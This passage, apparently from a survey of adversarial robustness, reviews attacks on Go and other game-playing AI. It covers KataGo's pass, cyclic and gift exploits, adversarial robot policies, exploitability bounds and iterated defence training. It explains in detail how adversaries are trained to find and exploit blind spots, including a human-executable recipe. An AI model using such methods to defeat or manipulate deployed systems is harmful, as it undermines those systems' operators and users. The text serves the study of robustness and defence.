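Lan and colleagues relied less on human judgement in an experiment on NoGo, a game with similar pieces in which captures are forbidden and a player with no legal move loses. The examiner was an AlphaZero-style program with 800 visits, and the victim was the same network without search. The verifier was an older kind of tree search that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the victim, yet it could confirm a mistake by the victim in half of the 20 test games. Although the examiner and victim shared a network, the verifier had a different design.

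Another approach is to use a game small enough to solve. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, cites the attack by Lan and colleagues and looks for its causes in games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, where the true value of a state is known. In tic-tac-toe, he could check an AlphaZero program's value estimate for every legal state. The program played perfectly only when it used search, and its value errors were largest on states it had rarely or never visited in training.

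For Connect Four, Grupen made a trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move it considered worst. This produced 52,768 different states near the end of the game in which its value estimate was badly wrong. The estimates range from −1 to +1, and their average squared error in these states was 2.36 out of a possible 4. Always choosing the worst move is no more realistic than wasting a turn, but the errors in these states are certain. They support the view that such programs generalise poorly to unfamiliar states and that search hides this weakness, though they don't confirm any particular example in Go.

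Grupen also tried a remedy in tic-tac-toe. During training, his program sometimes chose moves by its value estimates alone. For each state, it stored the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose value differed most from the original's. These changes reduced the average error on unfamiliar states from 1.44 to 0.64.

### Later uses of the idea

No one appears to have published a repeat of the attack on KataGo's more recent networks, so its success rates are for programs from 2022. Related research has used parts of the method. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which also looks for situations in which a fixed program fails, without using gradients or training an opponent. Its quality-diversity search collects many different failures instead of only the worst one, and it doesn't depend on the program's internals.

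*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) adds moves that are meant to have an effect. It records how they change KataGo's prediction of who will own each point, and uses these changes to compute the tension in a position. The tension measure stayed nearly the same whether KataGo used 20 visits for the original position and 2 for each changed one, or 200 and 20, with slight variations at the peaks for the smallest search. This is compatible with the blunders that Lan and colleagues found, because a measure based on many added moves can be steady even if one pair of stones in several hundred thousand makes the program miss the winning move.

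## Attacks made only of legal moves

In a move-sequence attack, the adversary only places stones and passes, like any other player, and KataGo plays its own replies. The objection that added stones come with an unrealistic history therefore doesn't apply.

### What an opponent can reach

If the victim's policy is fixed, so that the probability of each of its replies is known in every state, the perturbation set contains every state the adversary can reach by choosing its own legal moves while the victim chooses the others. The game usually starts from the empty board. After 200 moves it may have reached a position unlike any that good players produce, and no rule requires it to stay close to a normal one.

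The adversary has fewer lines of play to choose from because it doesn't control the victim's replies. If the victim always answers a given state in the same way, an adversary playing Black has 362 options for its first move and about 360 for its second, or roughly 130,000 lines of play. If it could also choose White's reply, it would have about 47 million.

This perturbation set depends on the victim, whereas the set of images allowed at 8/255 is the same for any image classifier. A Go program may therefore escape an attack because its style of play avoids positions it would misjudge. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who is bad at identifying poisonous mushrooms but seldom eats one because they hate mushrooms.

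The constant-in-the-ball definition can't be used here because there is no original input to compare against, but the exact definition still applies, since every position reached during the game has its own right answer. If komi rules out draws, one particular colour wins from the empty board under perfect play. A program that loses with both colours must therefore have made a mistake in at least one of the games, and no examiner is needed to establish this. But losing to a stronger player proves the same thing, so the adversary's wins only count as an attack if they come from something other than playing well.

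### Robots that fall over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this threat model with simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a second humanoid tries to stop it. The runner learned by self-play and observes the positions of its opponent's joints. An attacker who can't edit these observations can still change them by moving the opponent's body.

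Once the victim is fixed, only the adversary needs training, and the victim becomes part of its environment. Each time the adversary acts, the victim responds and the game reaches a new state. Gleave and colleagues could therefore use an ordinary reinforcement-learning method that rewarded the adversary for winning and penalized it for losing or drawing. They could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train their victims.

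The resulting blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. To test whether the pose caused the falls, the researchers used a "masked" runner, which always received a typical starting position for its opponent instead of the real one.

| Blocker | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained blocker | 47% | 78% |
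| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but far better against the adversary. The adversary therefore won almost entirely through what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain these wins, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games.

### An exploiter for AlphaZero

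A robot's joints move continuously, so the adversary could still attack through small adjustments. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to board games. Its exploiter is an AlphaZero-style program, but when its search reaches the opponent's turn, it draws a move from the opponent's own policy instead of assuming good play.

In the first Go experiments, the exploiter beat an AlphaZero program that the researchers had trained, however many search steps the victim used, though more search made the exploit slower to find. The exploiter didn't pass until the board was almost full. The victim then passed too, and the game ended with dead stones still on the board and counting for their owner. Until then, the victim had predicted a win. In one case, enough search lowered the victim's value for passing to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is a loss and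 1 is a win, but passing had already received so many visits that the victim still chose it.

In chess, the method beat a victim from early in training but failed against later ones. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the exploiter never won a game against the later victims and so had nothing to learn from.

According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of the work reports win rates in Go of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The victim was a private replica that had never played a rated human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by chaining together results against other programs, and their estimates ranged from about the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human. It was therefore still unclear whether the method worked against a program that was definitely superhuman.

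### Training an adversary for KataGo

Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can give KataGo's network any board and read its outputs, but not its weights. KataGo stays frozen throughout.

The adversary learns through a method called victim-play, in which it plays against KataGo instead of against itself. It trains only on its own turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

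The search also had to change, because ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will find good replies and so rejects any trap that a good reply refutes. The modified search, called A-MCTS-S, picks the attacker's moves in the usual way but samples the victim's moves from KataGo's policy. Suppose a trap wins if KataGo answers at X and loses if it answers at Y, and KataGo's policy gives X a probability of 0.9. An ordinary search assumes KataGo will answer at Y and values the trap at about 0, whereas A-MCTS-S values it at 0.9 and plays it.

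This model is exact only for a victim that doesn't search. A victim that searches may still find Y. A more accurate version, A-MCTS-R, runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the number of network evaluations by the victim's visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, one move would take about 2.5 million evaluations. The main experiments therefore use the model without victim search.

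The adversary's network started from random weights and needed about one forty-eighth of the victim's computation per evaluation. At first, such a network loses every game against full-strength KataGo. Timbers and colleagues seem to have met the same problem in chess. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. The KataGo project publishes networks from its whole training history, so the adversary first played an early, weak one and moved on to the next when it won more than half its games. For the attack on KataGo with search, the curriculum then roughly doubled the victim's visits at each step, from 2 up to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate at each step. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point, so the adversary could learn something even from games it lost.

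They report the cost of training alongside the win rate. Without a limit on cost, one could "attack" KataGo by training a better KataGo.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, which ends the game. In an invented example, Black, the adversary, holds a corner worth 90 points and has three stray stones elsewhere. White has 80 stones and one open area of 188 empty points around the stray stones. Komi in these experiments was 6.5.

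| | Black | White, with komi | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players remove the three stray stones | 90 | 277.5 | White by 187.5 |
| Board scored as it stands | 93 | 86.5 | Black by 6.5 |

In the second row, the 188 empty points touch stones of both colours, so they count for neither player. White had time to capture the stray black stones but passed before doing so.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% in every game and predicted an average lead of about 135 points. But if the adversary then passed, KataGo would lose by 86 points on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that these boards are too different from those in self-play.

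Critics have questioned whether this is a weakness at Go, since White would win under human scoring. One suggestion was that KataGo passes early because its developers gave it options for playing politely against humans. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched those options off. KataGo also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained under these rules at least as often as under any other set. KataGo's developer put the share at a few per cent, or perhaps 10% to 20% ignoring minor differences. The rules even remove dead stones before counting if they lie inside territory that is safe without its owner ever answering an attack.

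KataGo did make a mistake, since the correct move in a position depends on the rules in force. As critics point out, though, the mistake was about when to stop playing. KataGo had in effect correctly identified which stones would die. A little search also removes most of the problem. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and at 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit it.

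The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no useful move left outside its own safe territory. The first adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched program. When the researchers restarted the training against this version, a different attack emerged.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a chain that closes into a ring, then captures the whole ring. If KataGo is playing Black, the black ring has white stones inside it and more white stones surrounding it. Black can save the ring by capturing enough of the white stones inside or outside it, or by connecting it to a living group elsewhere, but must do so before White fills the ring's liberties.

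In one game that a Go expert on the team annotated, the adversary played White and the patched KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move.

1. By move 9, White's opening moves are so poor that Black is clearly ahead. KataGo puts its chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group will die, and Black surrounds it. Elsewhere White mostly plays close to the edges, leaving Black with a strong centre.
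3. From move 74, White uses the "dead" stones as the inner part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, White gradually closes in on the black stones around them from outside. Black, far ahead, often plays elsewhere.
4. Until move 189, a single simple move would save the ring and with it a huge lead. Even someone who had played for a few months might find it. Black doesn't play it, and White's move 189 makes escape impossible.
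5. Play goes on for another 109 moves, but Black can no longer make up the loss.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has records of such games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses just before the capture, often only one move earlier.

The table shows the adversary's results with 600 visits per move.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Games | Won by the adversary |
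|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The tests without the patch matter because they show that the cyclic attack doesn't depend on a weakness the patch creates. In a seki, a program that isn't allowed to pass has to attack first and so loses its stones. Another adversary in the same project learned to win this way, but only against the patched version.

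The match had only 50 games, so the true rate behind the 72% figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%. The match also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish in reasonable time, which makes a program somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread. Neither point changes the conclusion much, because KataGo is far above human level at a small fraction of ten million visits and still lost most of the games.

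Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing that KataGo needed, but under 2% as many games. Most of that computing went to the victim's search near the end of the curriculum. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

### Why more search helps only partly

A longer search corrects some of the mistakes. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of these positions.

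The final adversary set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against the ten-million-visit KataGo, an average of 8.4 moves separated the last chance to escape from the earliest possible capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 games against the weaker search. Because the network's evaluation stays wrong until the capture is close, the search has to read through most of those moves before the danger affects its averages. The expert also chose five positions from games lost at a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits on each, but it still picked a losing move in all five.

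The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against the million-visit KataGo. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape, because it modeled KataGo as a player without search and so predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. When the researchers replayed these positions with A-MCTS-R, the adversary found the right move in all five, although one or two required simulating the victim with as many as 100,000 visits.

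Stronger networks were not always safer either. Midway through training, the adversary had learned an earlier trick, in which it surrounded a large group with many single stones that KataGo could capture at once. This worked against strong networks without search, but less and less against one of the earliest networks. The expert thinks the weak network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group even though the network was no better at recognizing the trap.

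### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. It nevertheless won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings where the best humans would almost never win. The win rates could be low because the other programs judge rings better or because the adversary predicted their replies badly.

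Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He set up a group for the program to surround, then enclosed the surrounding ring, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He won 14 of 15 games on the KGS server against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available there at the time. He also won after giving it three, five and nine free stones at the start. A professional given nine stones would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

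More than one network has this weakness, and an attacker can exploit it without following an exact sequence of moves. The attacker can learn the method on an open program and use it on one whose network is secret.

The Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, reportedly made a similar point. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), roughly "Eight-time Go champion Ke Jie shares a sure way to beat AI", describes his remarks from a livestream in August 2026. Ke reportedly said that people can beat AI by playing dumb. By his account, researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found that they could do the same, even after giving the program nine handicap stones. He reportedly added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known this.

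A user posted the piece on the portal, which disclaims responsibility for the content, and no better source seems to confirm the quotations. Its description of weak programs and nine stones fits the published work, but its advice to play messily fits less well. Wang and colleagues tried simple opponents that played random moves or filled the board from the edge inwards, and these had next to no success against the patched KataGo, even when it played without search. The moves in a cyclic attack look foolish, but they have a purpose. Whether the attack would have worked on AlphaGo in 2017 is a guess, since DeepMind never released the program.

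### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu, KataGo's creator, has proposed as an explanation that the network may count a ring's liberties more than once. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information between nearby points, so information about one end of a long chain reaches the other end step by step. On a ring, it can travel all the way round, and the network may not detect that it has returned to a point already counted.

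Suppose, for example, that White needs four more moves to capture the ring, and Black needs six to capture the white stones inside. White wins this race even if Black moves first, so Black has to save the ring another way. But if the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, White seems to need eight moves. Black then seems to win the race even if White moves first, so playing elsewhere looks better than defending the ring.

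Wu's idea remains a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues found evidence that the closed ring itself matters. In a position from a real game, they opened the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This altered the score by at most one point and didn't change the best move or which groups lived or died. Yet many of KataGo's networks evaluated the two boards very differently.

They also compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. The activity differed mainly in two or three channels of the 26th layer (a channel is a grid of numbers, one per point of the board), and in those channels it differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with one that KataGo's developers had since trained on ring positions. When they altered a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, the channels showed nothing unusual. This links the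 channels to the mistake, though the cause may lie in earlier layers.

### The adversary that amateurs can beat

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and ordinary amateurs beat the cyclic adversary. One of the paper's authors, a novice, defeated it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. During a month open to the public on KGS, it played over 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

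No single scale of strength can describe these results. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go convert a difference in rating into an expected win rate. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits corresponds to a gap of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at 4,500 with only 512 playouts, when the top human was rated 3,845. On this scale, the adversary would be rated above 5,100, and amateurs should have no chance against it.

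Relations like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, are called non-transitive. Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that they become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger, which would make self-play a fairly safe way to train. The triangle is a counterexample at a very high level of play. It also shows that the adversary evidently didn't beat KataGo by being better at Go, which the win rates alone left open, because the adversary loses to beginners. The robot experiments give another example. The adversary beats the normal runner and loses to the masked one, although the normal runner does better against ordinary opponents.

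The adversary was at a disadvantage against the humans because its search still predicted the replies KataGo's network would make, which beginners seldom play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary already did poorly against some of KataGo's other networks.

### Is this an adversarial example?

Gleave and colleagues, like Gilmer and colleagues, count any input designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, and that includes a board with a doomed ring of stones. The narrower definition requires an original input to perturb, and a game played from the empty board has none.

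Timbers and colleagues compare their exploit to finding a picture of noise that a classifier labels "dog", rather than altering a picture of a dog until the classifier labels it "car". The analogy fits the pass attack well, because the final boards look nothing like normal play. It fits the cyclic attack less clearly, because the position with one stone recoloured can serve as the missing original. The two boards differ at a single point and have the same winner, so at least one of the two evaluations must be badly wrong, and the pair meets even the narrow definition.

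The adversary needed well over a hundred moves to produce the ring, and KataGo placed every stone of the ring itself. This differs from recolouring a stone, which no legal move can do. "Adversarial policy" is the better name for the attack because the attacker designs a way of playing. Calling the resulting boards adversarial examples is fine as long as readers don't infer that the boards are close to a normal position, or that a defence against small changes would cover them.

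## Measuring an attack without ε

The fifth assumption was that the ε-ball gives a single number for comparing attacks and defences. The cyclic attack on KataGo has no ε because it starts from the empty board and ends at a position that KataGo's own moves helped create. Game theory has a scale for comparing attacks and defences that doesn't require a distance between positions.

### Exploitability

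Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed player, beyond the value of the game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a player π is

expl(π) = max u(σ, π) − v.

The maximum is over every strategy σ available to the opponent, u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result when playing σ against π, and v is the opponent's result if both sides played perfectly.

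In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent has three simple options:

- Always rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- Always paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3
- Always scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

No mix of these can do better than the best of them, so the exploitability is 0.3. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

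Now suppose a researcher doesn't know the player's habits and tests an opponent who picks rock or paper at random. This opponent gains 0.1 per game on average, which proves that the player's exploitability is at least 0.1. A researcher who tests only scissors loses and misses the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) likewise describes adversarial policies as lower bounds on exploitability. Failed attacks don't lower the bound, so it can only rise as researchers find better attacks.

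In Go, if the attacker plays half the games with each colour, v is 0 whichever colour has the advantage. An attacker who wins a share w of the games then scores 2w − 1. The cyclic adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1, apart from sampling error. An attacker who wins 42% scores −0.16, which gives no useful lower bound because exploitability is never below 0.

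If a program always plays the same move in the same state, its true exploitability can only be 0 or 1. Suppose komi rules out draws and White wins under perfect play. The best opponent then wins every game as White. As Black, it needs only one line of play in which the program makes a losing mistake, because it can repeat that line in every game. If such a line exists, the exploitability is 1. A program that chooses some moves at random can score between 0 and 1, but any program that makes mistakes probably scores high. Exploitability would therefore identify a perfect player, but it may hardly distinguish KataGo from a much weaker program.

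Nobody can compute the exact value of a 19×19 position under perfect play, and small boards are difficult too. KataGo's opening books, which record its analysis of small boards, may be close to optimal on 7×7. On 8×8 they may cover most of the best openings but leave many less important lines uncertain, and an adversary can play into those lines.

### A stronger player also wins

Exploitability counts every win by an opponent, including wins that come from playing better Go. Tseng and colleagues trained one version of KataGo to resist cyclic attacks. At 4,096 visits, this version lost 59% of its games to their best adversary and 66% to the ordinary KataGo network of 2022, which also used 4,096 visits. The ordinary network won because it was slightly stronger, by about 107 Elo points, but a measure based on wins alone would rank it as the better attack.

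An attack needs a limit on what the attacker may do. For images, that limit is ε. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness that serve the same purpose.

The first is human robustness. An observer who knows everything about the game may ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some of the program's moves. The program lacks human robustness if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. A program that loses to the cyclic attack fails this test, because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring. A loss to a stronger player doesn't count against the program, because an amateur couldn't have saved the game.

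The word "consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes beginners who rush to capture stones that are already dead and so remove the stones an adversary needs without seeing the danger. The definition is a little generous to the human, since being asked at the critical moment is a hint. Tseng and colleagues place it between judging with hindsight and judging without it.

Training-compute robustness measures what an attack costs. If π uses an amount I of computing per move, its robustness at level p is

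R_p(π) is the least training compute needed to produce an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against π while using at most I compute per move.

Nobody can try every training method, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound on R. At the 50% level, the amount of training used to produce π is also an upper bound, because a copy of π wins half its games against π. If the attacker can read the program's weights, R at this level falls to zero, because the attacker can copy the program without any training. Tseng and colleagues therefore keep the earlier assumption that the attacker can query the victim's network but can't read its weights. KataGo's weights are public, so the measure describes a hypothetical attacker, chosen to make R informative.

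Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. The baseline is how quickly its win rate rises against a copy of itself that keeps a fixed number of visits. If the program needs much more extra search to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy, search isn't efficiently correcting the mistake the adversary exploits.

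### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developer began defending it in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that resembled the cyclic attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), even without search. But when Wang and colleagues continued the adversary's training against that network, the retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

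Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on a network from December 2023, which had trained on such positions for a year. The original adversary never beat it. After further training, a cyclic adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

They also trained another adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. This one found the "gift" attack, which involves no ring. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The adversary captures them, and KataGo would normally recapture one stone, but superko forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

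The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, and this network already plays at a superhuman level at 64. The attack became much weaker when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained under superko and receives an input that marks the banned moves, so it had the information it needed. But superko seldom decides a game, and self-play may offer few chances to learn when it does.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Against a network from May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training it while its results were still improving, because training games against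 a victim with so many visits had come to require a lot of compute.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks someone has already seen, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

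Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and with enough search it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But the next adversary usually found a ring that beat the new victim. After the ninth round of defence, the ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

To test the final victim against a fresh attack, they trained two more adversaries that had not seen the victims from the earlier rounds.

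- One won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much training compute as the victim. It leaves many of its own stones open to capture while the victim builds a long ring. At the end, the victim could save the ring by capturing some of them, but it connects two parts of the ring instead and fills the ring's last liberty but one.
- The other won 91% at 512 visits. It opens the game by passing several times.

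At 4,096 visits, these adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games. The training had therefore made the victim harder to beat when it searched deeply, though the ninth adversary shows that it was still vulnerable at that depth.

The rings differ in size, location and the shape of the group inside them, which is very small in some rounds and contains one or more kos in others. People see the same trick each time, and a player who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against the rest. The networks don't seem to generalise this way. Since the number of possible rings is enormous, removing them one at a time may take a very long time.

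Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days spent on all nine rounds of defence. A GPU-day here is one day's work by a single Nvidia V100 processor. A way to find attacks with less computation would therefore let defenders train against many more of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training with a varied population of opponents instead of only the latest version of the program, and updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Updating the victim this way changes the threat model, because every adversary described here trained against a victim that stayed fixed.

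### A different architecture

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from that network, as Wu's hypothesis would suggest. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points and can pass information between any two patches within one layer. They trained a 16-layer version from scratch through self-play. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it played about as well as the best humans, and at 65,536 it won two of three games against professionals.

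At 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic adversary, which amateurs can beat and which had never trained against the transformer. A version of that adversary trained against the transformer won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. This version also did well against a convolutional network trained for comparison, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness unique to transformers. The transformer even misjudged a hand-made ring on an 11×11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

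The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. When a program plays only copies of itself, its opponents rarely exploit its misjudgement of rings because they share it. They also cite concurrent work on a hybrid of the two architectures, which was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions but still failed on some.

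This experiment has become more relevant since KataGo itself switched to transformers. According to KataGo's project log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient, although training problems were probably still holding them back as of 15 September 2026. There is no mention of cyclic attacks in the log or in the May 2026 release notes for version 1.16.5. Nobody appears to have published a test of the attack on any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether it still works, though the earlier results give some reason to expect that a newly trained adversary would succeed.

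KataGo's published ratings can't reveal a weakness that all its networks share. According to the log, the rating games involve a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but all of them are KataGo networks. If every network misjudges rings, none will exploit the others, and the ratings will look normal.

### The same results in different units

The table restates the main results. The exploitability bound is 2w − 1, assuming the games are split evenly between the colours. The last column gives the opponent's total training compute as a share of the victim's.

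| Victim and visits | Opponent | Opponent wins | Exploitability is at least | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, 512 | Gift adversary | 91% | 0.82 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, 65,536 | New cyclic adversary | 56% | 0.12 | 9% |
| Nine-round victim, 512 | Fresh cyclic adversary | 81% | 0.62 | 5% |
| Nine-round victim, 65,536 | Ninth adversary | 42% | 0 | 26% |
| Nine-round victim, 4,096 | Ordinary KataGo, 2022 | 66% | 0.32 | 77% |
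| Transformer, 65,536 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 78% | 0.56 | 467% |

The 42% result shows how much the conclusion can depend on the unit of measurement. It adds nothing to the bound on exploitability, but it is strong evidence against human robustness, because the program loses two games in five through mistakes an amateur would avoid. Every victim in the table fails the test of human robustness in this way against its adversary. The nine-round victim's losses to the ordinary KataGo network aren't such evidence, because that network simply plays well.

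The transformer's 467% overstates the compute needed by an attacker who already has the adversary trained against KataGo. The transformer was trained for 563 GPU-days and its adversary for 2,632, but most of the adversary's training was spent learning the original attack on KataGo. Retraining it against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's compute. Similarly, the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of KataGo's compute, but the last stage of training took only 293 of these. An attacker who already has the earlier adversary therefore needs less than 1%.

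The attack's compute as a share of the victim's also depends on how long the victim has trained. The same 3,671 GPU-days would be about 17% of the compute used to train the 2022 network. The share fell to 9% partly because KataGo's training run continued, so the number of GPU-days is worth reporting beside the percentage.

Adversaries can win without searching more than the victim. In the attacks at 512 visits, the adversaries used 600 visits each, but their own networks are small, and only about half their visits call the victim's larger network. With no search at all, the two fresh adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 13% and 29% of their games, and with 64 visits they won between 55% and 91%.

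For inference-compute robustness, one can convert win rates into Elo points and divide the victim's gain by the number of times its visits doubled.

| Victim | Adversary | Change in visits | Adversary's win rate | Victim's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 to 10 million | 97.3% to 72% | 41 Elo |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 65% to 27% | 70 Elo |
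| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 75% to 56% | 37 Elo |
| Nine-round victim | Ninth adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 59% to 42% | 30 Elo |
| Nine-round victim | Fresh cyclic | 512 to 4,096 | 81% to 4% | 268 Elo |

For comparison, doubling KataGo's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points in ordinary games, according to an estimate in its log. The estimate is based on games with hundreds of playouts per move, and the benefit probably shrinks with deeper search, so it is only a rough standard for the first four rows. Tseng and colleagues instead compared each victim with a copy of itself, and similarly concluded that extra search works well against the fresh adversary but poorly against the strongest ones.

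All these figures depend on how good the attacker is. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversaries did badly against their victims at 16 visits or more, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. The ninth adversary later beat all three victims. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor versions of the attack. The effect of further training is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a method that worked against deep search.

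### Counting the turns tampered with

Other budgets limit what the attacker does during the game. The simplest one counts the turns on which the attacker alters what the program sees. Let bₜ be 1 if the attacker tampers at the program's t-th turn and 0 otherwise. A budget of B requires

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T ≤ B,

where T is the number of turns the program has.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) tested this idea on programs that play Atari video games. Its "strategically-timed" attack alters the program's input only at selected steps. In five games, it reduced the program's score as much as an attack at every step, while altering the input a quarter as often. A second attack used a series of altered inputs to steer the program towards a chosen state, and succeeded more than 70% of the time.

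The annotated game in which KataGo lost its ring lasted 298 moves, so KataGo had about 149 turns. An attacker who tampered on a quarter of them would use a budget of about 37 turns. But tampering on one turn can be enough. In Lan and colleagues' example, KataGo had to play E1 to kill a large group, and altering the board on that turn made it play elsewhere.

This count measures how often the attacker interferes but not by how much, so each altered board still needs its own perturbation set. It also can't be used to rank the attacks on KataGo described above. Their adversaries only play legal moves and never alter KataGo's input, so B = 0 for all of them, whether they win or lose.

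### Limiting how strangely the opponent plays

For attacks made of legal moves, one can limit how far the opponent departs from normal behaviour. Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that a normal opponent plays move a in state s, and σ(a | s) the adversary's probability. A behaviour budget β requires, in every state,

½ · Σ |σ(a | s) − π₀(a | s)| ≤ β,

where the sum runs over all legal moves. With β = 0, the adversary has to play normally, and with β = 1 it may do anything. If it always makes a move that a normal player would choose 2% of the time, its departure in that state is 0.98.

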